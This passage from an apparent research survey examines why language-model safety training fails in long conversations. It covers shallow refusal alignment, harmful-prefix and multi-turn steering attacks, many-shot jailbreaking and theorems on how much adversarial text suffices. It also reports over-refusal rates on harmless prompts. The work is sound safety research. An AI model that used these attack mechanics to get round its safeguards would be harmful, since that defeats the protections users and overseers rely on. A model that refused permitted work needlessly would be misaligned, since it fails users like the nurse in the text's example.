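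- no history
- the real conversation, including the assistant's unrequested recommendation
- a neutral conversation of the same length and number of rounds, for instance about opening hours and lost cards
- the customer's real messages with the assistant's replies made neutral.

Comparing the real conversation with the neutral one measures the effect of what was said. Comparing the neutral one with no conversation measures the effect of having talked at all. The fourth version shows how much the assistant's own replies contributed.

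The researchers would have to choose the real histories before they know how the last reply turns out. If they used only conversations that ended in a breach, they would select the histories most likely to produce another breach.

A second part would measure how much extra attempts help the attacker. The same attacker would send twenty messages, either all in one conversation or one in each of twenty fresh conversations, and could read every earlier reply in both cases, so only the model's context would differ. If the success rates match, the extra attempts account for the advantage of a long conversation. If the attacker succeeds more often in the single conversation, its history accounts for the difference.

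People who don't know which version a reply came from should check the automatic judge's labels, including a random sample of the replies it called safe. Otherwise, a judge that becomes more likely to call the same reply unsafe as a conversation gets longer could create the effect being tested.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, such a test would need only about 435 independent conversations for each kind of history. They would have to cover many different rules and requests, because repeated replies to the same request tend to have the same outcome. Jordan found that precision depended on the number of requests, not on how often each was repeated. By that measure, Salmani and Lewis's sample size is two requests, although they ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and goal.

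## What safety fine-tuning teaches, and what training on whole dialogues adds

If earlier turns can change whether a model refuses a request, the cause may be how the model learned to refuse. Most safety training examples pair one prompt with one reply, and a model can get nearly all of them right by learning how to begin a refusal.

### A refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied Llama 2 and Gemma models, which newer models have since replaced. They gave 330 harmful requests to each chat model and to its base model, the version before any safety training, and used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

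The Llama 2 chat model opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of cases. The base model, Llama-2-7B, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its answer with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of five phrases they used. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0% with its best phrase. Neither base model had any safety training, but both had been trained on enough ordinary text to continue a refusal once it had begun.

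A developer could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it how to begin. To find out whether real safety training works this way, the team took harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model at each token *k*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

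Here *x* is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that token. A high value means training changed what the model would write next. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after them, so once a harmful answer was well underway, the chat model would continue it much as its base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The weakness appears once a harmful reply has begun. The Llama 2 chat model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases when its answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and in 57.0% when it contained the first 40.

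Shallow training is also easy to undo by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on a harmless task, summarising dialogues, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens of each reply and a weak one on later tokens, the rate rose to only 3.2%. This is good evidence that the model's refusals depended on those few tokens.

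### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of a harmful answer *h* is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that first token:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8, so that the harmful answer has a 40% chance. If training cuts only the first number, to 0.001, the total falls to 0.08% and the model does very well on a safety test. But if anything gets that first token written, including an unlucky random draw, the chance of the rest is still 80%.

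Neither of the usual training stages changes the second number much. In the supervised stage, people write refusals that start at the first word, because nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then stops. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

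Qi and colleagues trained a model on what they call safety recovery examples, which teach it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training text began with the refusal, and otherwise the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Ordinary training data contains nothing like this second kind of text, because it breaks off in mid-sentence and reads like a mistake. The team also included harmless instructions with the model's original answers so that it would otherwise behave as before.

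After this training, a five-token harmful start led to harmful content in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%, and a 40-token start did so in 4.5%, down from 57.0%. The model lost little general quality. An attack that uses a program to optimise the prompt's wording still succeeded on 18.4% of the same requests, down from 36.5%.

Recovery training also has a depth limit. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models trained this way much longer harmful openings. After 500-token openings, the models refused only about 40% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that the training had moved the point of failure further into the reply. Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the more deeply trained models, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

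### From one reply to a whole conversation

In dialogue, a model that refuses only at the opening of a reply may also fail to recover once the conversation has gone wrong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue something similar in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. In their account, someone steers the model until a helpful opening is the natural way to begin the next reply, and that opening takes the place of the refusal.

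That is an inference, because the evidence for shallow alignment comes from single replies. In a conversation, each reply has a new opening, so a model that has given one harmful reply gets another chance to refuse in the next. Zhang and colleagues' work suggests that models can use this chance. When they interrupted harmful replies and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, models with good safety training refused more than 95% of the time, even after long stretches of harmful text. In an ordinary conversation, that marker comes before every reply.

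But the requests in those tests were openly harmful. In the bank example, the customer's last message only asked the assistant to confirm an earlier remark. A fresh opening helps little when the latest message contains no reason to refuse.

Long contexts can also weaken refusals through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes an attack that relies on this ability. In 2024 tests, further fine-tuning mostly meant that the attack needed a longer prompt, and did not stop it at every length. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the effect in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, so it does not come from one company's training. The attack puts all its examples in a single message, though, so this doesn't test a real conversation either.

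A more direct way to find out is to train a model on whole conversations and see whether it then does better in them.

### SaFeR-Steer, stage by stage

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models that read images as well as text, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

They began with existing collections of single questions about images. A model expanded these questions into the user's side of dialogues that were harmless, risky but disguised, or openly adversarial. Of the openly adversarial dialogues, they kept only those that had worked against a fixed target model.

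Two other models then acted out the dialogues. One played the user and rewrote each message to fit the conversation so far, while the other wrote careful replies. A dialogue went into the training set only if every reply met a safety threshold and the replies were helpful on average. This left 12,934 dialogues of up to ten rounds, averaging about six. The Qwen models learned to imitate the replies in them.

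The last stage used reinforcement learning with a tutor, a model that scores each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness and then writes the next user message in response to it. If the Qwen model gives way a little, the tutor can press on that point, which a script written in advance cannot do. The reward for a whole dialogue combines the worst reply with the average one:

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{r}$$

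where $r_t$ is the score of reply *t*, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight on the worst. Take a dialogue in which nine replies score 1 and one scores 0. The average is 0.9, which looks good, but with λ at 0.5 the reward is only 0.45. The method plays out five versions of each dialogue and makes the replies in the better versions more probable.

Removing the supervised stage lowered the smaller model's safety score over several turns the most, from 55.6 to 24.5. Removing either the tutor's adaptive messages or the special weight on the worst reply lowered it only to 51.1.

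### How much safety single-turn training loses

Hu and colleagues compared their models with others trained on single exchanges. The table gives the safety pass rate, averaged over five test sets.

| Safety training | 3B, single turn | 3B, several turns | 7B, single turn | 7B, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.3 | 12.6 | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| TIS (single turns) | 73.2 | 26.9 | 82.5 | 36.7 |
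| SPA-VL (single turns) | 73.5 | 23.8 | 77.1 | 37.3 |
| SaFeR-VLM (single turns) | 72.0 | 32.4 | 74.5 | 55.2 |
| SaFeR-Steer (dialogues) | 81.8 | 55.6 | 87.9 | 64.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models trained on single turns lose over 40% of their safety over several turns. The figure is in percentage points. It holds for TIS and SPA-VL, which lost between 40 and 50 points, but not for SaFeR-VLM, which lost 19 at the larger size. SaFeR-Steer itself lost 23 points at that size, although it ended with a higher score than SaFeR-VLM.

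Part of the drop also comes from the scoring. A single reply passes only with the top mark of 3, while a dialogue passes if its replies average at least 2.8. A reply that refuses correctly but lectures the user scores 2, and two such replies make a six-round dialogue fail even if the other four score 3. A loss of 46 points therefore doesn't mean that 46 more dialogues in every hundred contained something harmful. The scores also vary a lot with the threshold. SaFeR-Steer's 64.9 becomes 72.6 under a slightly looser rule and 45.2 under a stricter one.

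Counts of bad replies are easier to interpret. Without the new training, 82% of the smaller model's dialogues contained at least one unsafe reply, and 56% ended with a failure. With it, the figures were 32% and 2.6%. If both counts use the same cut-off, the original model recovered by the end in about a third of the dialogues where it had given an unsafe reply, and the trained model did so in about nine out of ten. This comes closer than anything in the work on shallow alignment to testing whether a model can recover mid-conversation, and these models could learn to do so.

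### Poor training or fixed weights

In the study's most informative comparison, Hu and colleagues used the same method to train two versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, one on single turns and one on dialogues, then gave both the same multi-turn test.

| Training data | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Single turns | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Dialogues | 41.6 | 55.5 |

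The untreated model scored 12.6. More training on single turns made the result slightly worse, while more training on dialogues improved it further.

Differences in what the two versions were trained on can explain the 38-point gap between them, but fixed weights can't, because neither version's weights change during a conversation.

Nearly every failure described so far has at least two possible explanations. When a model refuses at the first turn and gives in at the eighth, a safeguard set in advance may be unable to cope with a changing conversation, or the developer may never have trained the model on conversations that long. A developer can fix the second problem before release by using better data with the same kind of safeguard. Training on the instruction hierarchy may have a similar gap, since only a small part of Mu and colleagues' main training mixture had more than one round.

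The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A six-round dialogue gives a model six replies to learn from, so the two training sets may have differed in quantity as well as form. The test dialogues also came from much the same process as the training dialogues, which favours the model trained on dialogues.

Zhang and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that the weights can do more than training has drawn out of them. Besides inserting the marker, they trained a simple classifier to read the model's activations at that point. It detected harmful replies almost every time, even 2,500 tokens in, and the model's weights stayed exactly as they were. The information needed to stop was already in the network, but ordinary safety training had not made the model act on it so late in a reply. (The method itself is a check that runs while the model writes, so it isn't a form of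 training.)

None of this shows that better data could remove every failure. More dialogue training might remove the failures that are left, but according to a theoretical argument about frozen models, some must remain.

### Which reply to reward

Researchers who train on dialogues disagree about which rounds of a conversation to train on. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, object to training only on the last round, because a model in use has to produce every reply, and harm can build up over several rounds before it becomes visible.

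Their method scores a reply by how the conversation ends. At some round, the model in training writes two alternative replies, *r* and *r′*, to the same conversation so far, *s*. An attacking model then continues the dialogue from each, to a maximum of five rounds, and a reward model rates the two endings for safety and helpfulness. Training adjusts the model until

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r' \mid s)}\right) \approx R(\text{ending after } r) - R(\text{ending after } r')$$

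The left side measures how far training has shifted the model towards *r* and away from *r′*. The right side measures how much better the conversation went after *r* than after *r′*. If the ending scores 0.9 after *r* and 0.2 after *r′*, and η is 1, training should roughly double the odds of *r* over *r′*.

In the bank example, this kind of training could catch the mistake at turn 6. The friendly remark about the index fund looks minor on its own, and a scorer reading only that reply might accept it. But the conversation that includes the remark ends with a clear recommendation at turn 10, and the one without it probably doesn't, so training would favor the reply without the remark.

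Guo and colleagues ran three cycles in which they improved the attacking model and the target model in turn. They report that the target became safer in single-round and multi-round tests without refusing more harmless requests. They used Llama 2 7B and Zephyr 7B, which are now old models.

*SHALLOWDEFEND*, by contrast, rewards only the last reply. Ma and colleagues argue that the early turns of a steered conversation are mostly harmless, so rewards for them would be too easy to earn. Their method also makes use of shallow alignment. They reason that if the first few tokens decide how a reply goes, the developer should decide what those tokens contain. The model therefore writes a line about the user's likely intent, then a line with its decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply.

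The training conversations come from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, and the model writes out its decision to "refuse" or "comply". A program can therefore check the decision and set the reward without a judge model. In another version, a judge model scores the reply, and the model has a third option, to redirect the user safely.

The decision line provided most of the protection. When Ma and colleagues removed it and kept everything else, the model did worse against human-written steering than with no defence. They also wrote "refuse" on the decision line of a model that had the format but no extra training, and it gave safe replies to all 104 harmful final messages in the test. A refusal phrase had similarly made an untrained Llama 2 look safe two years earlier.

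In tests by Ma and colleagues, spreading the final reward over all the replies made the model less safe. This doesn't settle the argument with Guo and colleagues or with Hu and colleagues, because Ma and colleagues only divided up the last reply's score, while the other two methods score an early reply separately, based on its content or its consequences.

They retrained MTSA and several other methods on the same conversations, so the methods can be compared more fairly than by using the results in the original papers. The table shows the main results. Its safety columns give the percentage of conversations in which GPT-5 mini judged the last reply safe.

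| Model and training | Safe, average of five test sets | Safe against human-written steering | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none added | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| Imitation of safe dialogues | 75.9 | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| MTSA | 69.2 | 47.1 | 10.8 |
| ShallowDefend, program checks decision | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 |
| ShallowDefend, judge scores reply | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, none added | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 |
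| Imitation of safe dialogues | 59.9 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
| MTSA | 84.8 | 70.9 | 38.4 |
| ShallowDefend, program checks decision | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 |
| ShallowDefend, judge scores reply | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 |

Every method in the table made both models safer, but by very different amounts. MTSA added 9 points on Llama and 39 on Qwen, so a method's benefit on one model is a poor guide to its benefit on another. MTSA training also had no effect on Qwen until Ma and colleagues corrected a setting. They openly report correcting settings for other methods too, but a team comparing its own method with rivals has more reason to tune its own carefully.

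Some of ShallowDefend's gain did not require training. When the system prompt alone asked Qwen to write its assessment and decision first, its average rose from 46.1 to 71.8. The same instruction added only 6 points on Llama.

### Unfamiliar steering

ShallowDefend trained models on five kinds of scripted steering. On held-out requests delivered in those same ways, the Llama version with the program-checked reward gave a safe last reply 98.8% of the time. The rate was 96.6% on an unfamiliar set of conversations generated largely by programs, but only 58.5% on the conversations that Scale AI's human testers wrote in 2024.

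The human-written conversations are also replays, so a person who could adapt to the model's replies would probably do better. Ma and colleagues leave adaptive attackers as an open question.

The gap between the methods is also narrower against human steering than it is on average. For Qwen, the program-checked version's 75.2% and MTSA's 70.9% each have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the test doesn't show which is better.

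All this training targets deliberate steering. The harmful conversations in these studies come from simulated attackers, and the rest are ordinary harmless dialogues. They don't appear to include a user whose distress deepens over an evening, or an assistant that gradually loses its persona without any pressure from the user. A model might apply some of what it learned to those cases, but a better score against attackers is weak evidence that it would.

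### Longer conversations

Hu and colleagues also tested their smaller model on SafeMT, a benchmark that other researchers built. The table gives attack success rates by the number of turns in the dialogue, using SafeMT's method of counting.

| Length | Before dialogue training | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 25.55% | 6.15% | 76% |
| 4 turns | 41.85% | 16.65% | 60% |
| 6 turns | 38.40% | 17.65% | 54% |
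| 8 turns | 33.50% | 20.75% | 38% |

The training helped at every length, and on dialogues its creators had not written, which eases some of the doubt about the tests they wrote themselves. But its benefit shrank as the dialogues got longer. Neither general difficulty nor unfamiliar length explains the decline. The model without this training did better at eight turns than at four, and the training dialogues ran to ten rounds.

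Eight turns is still a short conversation. MTSA trained on up to five rounds, ShallowDefend on up to seven and SaFeR-Steer on up to ten. By comparison, Salmani and Lewis followed models to their 51st reply, and the coding sessions in *CONTEXTECHO* ran to more than a thousand user turns. If dialogue training behaves like recovery training, which held up over the lengths it covered and then weakened, a model trained on ten rounds might do no better at fifty than it did before that training, though none of these studies tested this.

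Models can be trained on longer dialogues, but this takes more compute. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained has to generate every reply in a dialogue, and each reply adds to the text it must process for the next one. The number of directions a conversation could take also grows with every round, so the same number of dialogues covers a smaller share of them.

### Needless refusals

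A model can get a perfect score for resisting steering by refusing everything, so a gain in safety is worth less if the model also refuses more harmless requests. The last column of the comparison between MTSA and ShallowDefend gives results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. ShallowDefend at least doubled the share of these prompts that each model refused. With the program-checked reward, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 7.2% to 26.4% on XSTest and from 15.6% to 56.8% on another test of the same kind.

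MTSA originally reported that its method caused no extra refusals. In the rerun, this was true for Llama but far from true for Qwen, which refused 38.4% of the harmless prompts. MTSA's strong score against human steering on Qwen is therefore partly due to the model refusing more prompts of any kind.

These rates are for single prompts, and the chance of a needless refusal grows over a conversation, as the chance of a successful attack does. Suppose a nurse asks five harmless questions about overdoses in one session, and Qwen refuses each at its XSTest rate of 26.4%. If the refusals are independent, she has a 78% chance of at least one, compared with 31% for the untreated model.

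SaFeR-Steer's helpfulness scores rose along with its safety scores, with the smaller model's multi-turn helpfulness score going from 27.1 to 70.3. This is encouraging, but under the rubric the judge should not mark down a correct refusal, and most of the test dialogues were built to contain a risk. The gain could therefore come from better refusals, and may not show how the model treats a nurse.

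Recovery training doesn't have to make a model refuse harmless requests more often. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a Gemma 2 model trained to break off harmful answers refused 12.8% of the XSTest prompts, down from 14.0% before the training. Each harmful request in that training came in a single prompt, and the model practised refusing it either from the first word or partway through an answer. In dialogue training, the model has to judge what a user wants from messages that may each look innocent, and people with harmless purposes send such messages too.

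In the program-checked version of ShallowDefend, the model can only comply or refuse, because a program can check a decision only if every conversation has a single correct label. Neither response may be right for someone in distress. A person who mentions suicide in the fortieth message, for example, needs a different kind of reply, which only the version with a judge allows.

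## The argument that no fixed measure can be enough

Dialogue training reduced failures in these studies but never eliminated them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that some failures must remain. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if training makes a bad behaviour rare but not impossible, some input will reliably trigger it, with or without a system prompt.

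The Behavior Expectation Bounds framework deals with one kind of behaviour at a time, such as politeness, and gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average score of the sentences it might write next. Fine-tuning is meant to raise that average, and an attacker looks for an input that lowers it.

### Five assumptions and a length

The main theorem rests on five assumptions:

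1. The model is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved one. The probability it gives to any text is αP₋ + (1−α)P₊, where P₋ is the bad part, P₊ is the good part, and α is the bad part's weight before the model has read anything. The weight can be tiny but not zero.
2. The two parts stay different. On text that the bad part would write, the KL divergence between them is on average more than β per sentence, however much text has come before.
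3. The bad part stays bad. Whatever the input, its next sentence has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is a negative number.
4. The weights are frozen while the model is in use.
5. The input can be as long as it needs to be.

It follows that some input with a length, in sentences, of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

brings the model's average score below γ + ε. If γ is −0.8 and ε is 0.1, the next sentence will score below −0.7 on average, which makes the model nearly as bad as its bad part.

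The proof works because the mixture changes as the model reads. Its next sentence blends what the two parts would write, and after a text *c* the bad part's share of the blend is

$$w(c) = \frac{\alpha P_-(c)}{\alpha P_-(c) + (1-\alpha)P_+(c)}$$

The share grows when the bad part was more likely than the good part to have produced *c*. Suppose log 1/α is 30, so α is about one in ten trillion, and each sentence favours the bad part by β = 20, which multiplies its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. After one sentence the odds are still 22,000 to 1 against the bad part, but after two they are 22,000 to 1 in its favour. Making the bad part a million times rarer at the start would add only 0.7 of a sentence to the guaranteed length.

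Nobody can separate a real model into these two parts, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. The chat version of Llama 2 13B served as the good part, and a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly served as the bad part. For agreeableness, they estimated β at 20. Across the Llama models and behaviours they studied, their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 for log 1/α and from 5 to 20 for β. With ε at 0.1, these ranges give guaranteed lengths of about one to seven sentences.

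### What a system prompt and the model's own replies add

A second theorem adds a system prompt of |*s*| sentences. The sufficient length becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log 4\right) + \frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s|}{\delta}} + 1$$

Here β′ is an upper limit on how much a sentence favours the good part on average, σ measures how much sentences vary, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The system prompt shifts the mixture towards the good part, and the attacker's text has to cancel that shift. If β′ is 30 and β is 20, one and a half sentences of the attacker's text can cancel one sentence of system prompt. The text length sufficient for the attack therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

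According to a third theorem, the model's good replies have the same effect in a conversation. Each one stays in the context and favours the good part, so the user's messages have to cancel the effect of all these replies too.

The table gives the sufficient lengths, calculated using the paper's estimates for agreeableness (β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50) and assumed values for the other parameters (log 1/α = 30, ε = δ = 0.1).

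| Situation | Sufficient length of the user's text, in sentences |
|---|---|
| One message, no system prompt | 1.7 |
| The same, with the best of 1,000 replies shown to the user | 2.0 |
| One message after a system prompt of ten sentences | 21 |
| Conversation with five good replies of five sentences each, no system prompt | 72 |

In the last row, the 25 sentences of replies add 37.5 sentences through the leading term, and an allowance for chance variation adds another 28. The second row comes from another theorem, about a deployer who generates many replies and uses a scoring program to choose the best. Choosing this way adds only the logarithm of the number of replies, divided by β, so even 1,000 replies barely change the result.

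### The bound against the experiment

Wolf and colleagues also tested the chat version of Llama 2 13B with inputs of the kind used in the proof. Its score fell as the inputs grew longer, and the model's default system prompt delayed the fall by about one sentence. By the formula, even a one-sentence system prompt would raise the sufficient length by 3.6 sentences, and a ten-sentence prompt would raise it by more than 19.

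The two results don't conflict, because the theorem gives a length that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Some 21-sentence input defeats the ten-sentence prompt, but a three-sentence input might also defeat it. The formula also assumes that every sentence of the prompt pulls towards the good part as strongly as β′ allows, and a real instruction may pull much less. "Never recommend a particular investment" could open a transcript in which the assistant obeys or one in which it doesn't, so it may hardly favour the good part.

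A deployer therefore can't use the theorem to argue that a longer system prompt gives more protection. In their appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe the lengths of the attacker's input as upper bounds and say that shorter inputs could work, although their statement that the length "must be linear" in the length of the prompt suggests otherwise.

The numbers are also uncertain. When the team fitted a curve to the model's actual behaviour, log(1/α)/β was about 3 sentences, compared with 1.5 in the worked example. Both are short, but one is twice the other for the same model and behaviour. That behaviour was agreeableness, which is very different from behaviour involving weapons or self-harm.

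### Whether a real model contains a lasting bad part

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, so the first assumption means little without the next two, which require the bad part to stay distinct and stay bad over text of any length. Many imaginable models with a non-zero failure rate have no such part.

If a model writes a bad sentence 5% of the time, whatever came before, it can fail at any moment, but no input raises its failure rate above 5%. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false for this model. The theorem doesn't apply because the model's runs of bad sentences become too rare as they get longer. If the bad part always wrote bad sentences, the model would have to produce a bad run of any length with probability at least α. Even if α were one in ten trillion, a run of eleven bad sentences from this model would be less likely than that.

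A non-zero failure rate is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply. The paper's abstract suggests otherwise if it is read without the phrase "within the limits of this framework". The theorem assumes a strong form of history dependence, in which enough bad text makes further bad text almost certain, and gives the amount of text needed. Because the theorem assumes this property, it isn't evidence that real models have it.

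Only experiments can provide evidence for that, and the results are mixed. Llama 2's tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has begun fits the assumption well. So does Wolf and colleagues' finding that the chat model's probabilities moved towards those of the badly behaved copy as the input grew. But at that point some of the chat model's replies were bad while others still tried to avoid the bad behaviour. Some replies were also safe at the end of Salmani and Lewis's long conversations.

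Dialogue training affects whether this assumption holds, because it teaches a model to return to good behaviour after a bad reply. If a model had at least a 1% chance of recovering at every sentence, whatever the history, it would contain no lasting bad part and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Such a model could still be unsafe, since it could write bad sentences 99% of the time after some inputs. To be safe in the strictest sense, a model would need a negligible failure rate after every possible history, and the theorem doesn't show that this is impossible.

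### Existence, search and length

The proof shows that a successful input exists, but not that an attacker can find it. It refutes only the claim that a model never fails. A model could satisfy all five assumptions and still meet a standard based on its failure rate in ordinary use or on the effort an attack takes. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute have broken every system they tested, as the theorem would predict, but the time they needed rose from minutes to hours.

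Wolf and colleagues reply to this objection in two ways. They extend the theorem from one input to a whole class of inputs. With the figures above, at least 90% of the inputs in that class would work at a length of just over five sentences. They also show that their method works on a real model without access to its true bad part. However, that model's weights are public. Someone attacking a closed model has to search by trial and error, and the theorem puts no limit on how long the search takes.

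Limiting message length doesn't help if the estimates are about right, since a few sentences are enough. Making the bad part rarer doesn't help much either. With β at 20, training would have to shrink α to roughly e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to push the sufficient length past 1,000 sentences. Reducing β would help far more, since at 0.1 the original α gives a sufficient length of 337 sentences.

Safety fine-tuning may move β in the wrong direction. The team estimated β to be about five times lower for the pretrained model than for the chat model, which suggests that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If training raised log 1/α from 6 to 30 and β from 4 to 20, the bad part's initial weight would fall from one in 400 to one in ten trillion, yet the sufficient length would drop from 2.4 sentences to 1.7. The paper leaves this as a conjecture, based on two behaviours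 in one family of models.

### Early replies in theory and in tests

In the worked example, an attacker needs far more text in a conversation than in a single message. In tests, attackers often do better over several turns, as they did against most of the models Cisco tried.

One reason is that the theorem assumes the model's early replies come from its good part. Wolf and colleagues have in mind a user who asks outright for a racist remark and gets a refusal, which stays in the context and makes later refusals more likely. A user who steers the model avoids these refusals by opening with harmless messages. The replies to them are ordinary help, which may favour neither part. If a later reply goes slightly wrong, as the bank assistant's did at turn 6, it shifts the model towards its bad part, just as a bad sentence from the user would.

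The theorem and the tests also compare different things. The theorem concerns an attacker who already has the best possible input and so doesn't need a conversation, while real attackers use the conversation to look for that input.

Experiments that isolated the effect of earlier replies support the theorem only in part. Refusals inserted into a steered conversation made models less compliant. But in Jordan's tests, a large request designed to be refused made Claude Opus 5 more willing to grant a smaller one that followed, whereas under the theory a refusal should only have helped it resist.

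### Filters with a limited budget

The theorem covers the frozen model, alone or with a program that picks the best of several replies. It does not cover other programs that a deployer can put around the model. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers need methods that control a model while it runs.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, ask whether adding a filter would be enough. A model's support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. They call a training method support-preserving if it makes harmful outputs less likely without removing them from that set, and argue that most safety training works this way. A bounded filter checks or chooses among the model's outputs but can make only a fixed number of queries, because users won't wait long for a reply.

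Their argument depends on the filter using less computation than the model. The model may reason at length before it answers, while the filter has to decide quickly. Earlier work in cryptography constructed cases in which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones, although a generator with a secret key can. These worst cases show that no efficient filter can catch everything, but they don't show that filters miss much in practice. Dutt and colleagues conclude only that bounded filtering "may fail to eliminate all harmful outputs".

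Knowing that a prohibited reply has a nonzero probability is also a weak guide to risk. If a model gave such a reply once in 10¹⁵ replies, a service that sent 100 billion replies a day would produce one about every 27 years. The danger comes from inputs that raise the probability, and we can't tell how far an input can raise it just from knowing that it starts above zero. Many services also never sample the least likely tokens, which cuts those tokens' probability to zero. That wouldn't defeat the argument about mixtures, because bad replies are no longer unlikely once the bad part of the mixture dominates.

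Dutt and colleagues then tested several kinds of filter on a range of current models, from one that picks the reply with the lowest keyword score to a layered one that also looks for exploit patterns and step-by-step instructions. The prompts came from cybersecurity scenarios and a public safety dataset. Larger query budgets lowered the rate of harmful output for every model and filter, but the rate always levelled off above zero.

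That floor is hard to interpret because they labelled replies by keywords, and a refusal that names the danger can contain the same words as a harmful answer. If the keywords wrongly flagged 3% of safe replies, the measured rate could settle near 3% with no harmful replies left. A curve that is flat over the budgets they tried might also fall again at larger ones.

### A formula for when a model tips

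Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, try to predict when a failure will happen, which goes further than the claim that failures must exist. Their *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) derived a formula for a single attention head. Their *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), published in *Patterns* in October 2026, tested the formula on small models. A follow-up, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), extends the work to larger models and conversations.

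The formula uses three vectors of activations from a late layer of the network. *C* is the average over the conversation so far. *B* is the average over six sample phrases that express a desirable answer, and *D* is the same for an undesirable one. The dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, is large when they are long and point the same way. Attention favours content with a large dot product, so the three vectors compete. The number of good steps before the output turns bad is approximately

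$$n^* = \frac{C\cdot(D-B)}{B\cdot(B-D)}\; e^{\,B\cdot(C-B)}$$

If the conversation is already closer to the bad answer (*C·D* greater than *C·B*), the output is bad from the start and *n\** counts as zero. If it is closer to the good answer, the output starts good. It stays good when *B·B* is greater than *B·D*, because each good sentence reinforces the next. When *B·D* is greater, each good sentence moves the model towards the bad answer until it switches.

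Suppose *C·B* is 2, *C·D* is 1, *B·B* is 1.5 and *B·D* is 2. The fraction is −1 divided by −0.5, or 2, and the exponential is e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. Their product is about 3.3, which rounds up to four good steps before the switch.

The formula doesn't show that every fixed measure must fail, because it includes a case in which the model never tips. Training could in principle arrange the vectors so that good answers reinforce themselves. Johnson and Huo argue that training reshapes the competition without removing it, but that doesn't settle whether a user can always find a conversation that favours the bad side.

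The first test on small models covered six models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, and three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. In 16 of 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the output would turn bad at once or later. Always predicting "at once" would have been right in 13. A method that is right 13 times in 18 on average would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time, so the formula's advantage could be luck. Adding a 12-billion-parameter model brought the score to 19 of 21. Johnson and Huo call this highly significant, but they compare it with a coin toss.

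"Bad" also had a broad meaning in these tests. When a language model sorted the generated sentences as a check, off-topic and degenerate text counted as bad along with harmful text, and very small models often ramble. None of the models in the prediction test was a modern chat model with safety fine-tuning. In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, said that the simplified model can't represent safety training and that the results weren't significant. Johnson replied that the tested models share their basic design with frontier systems.

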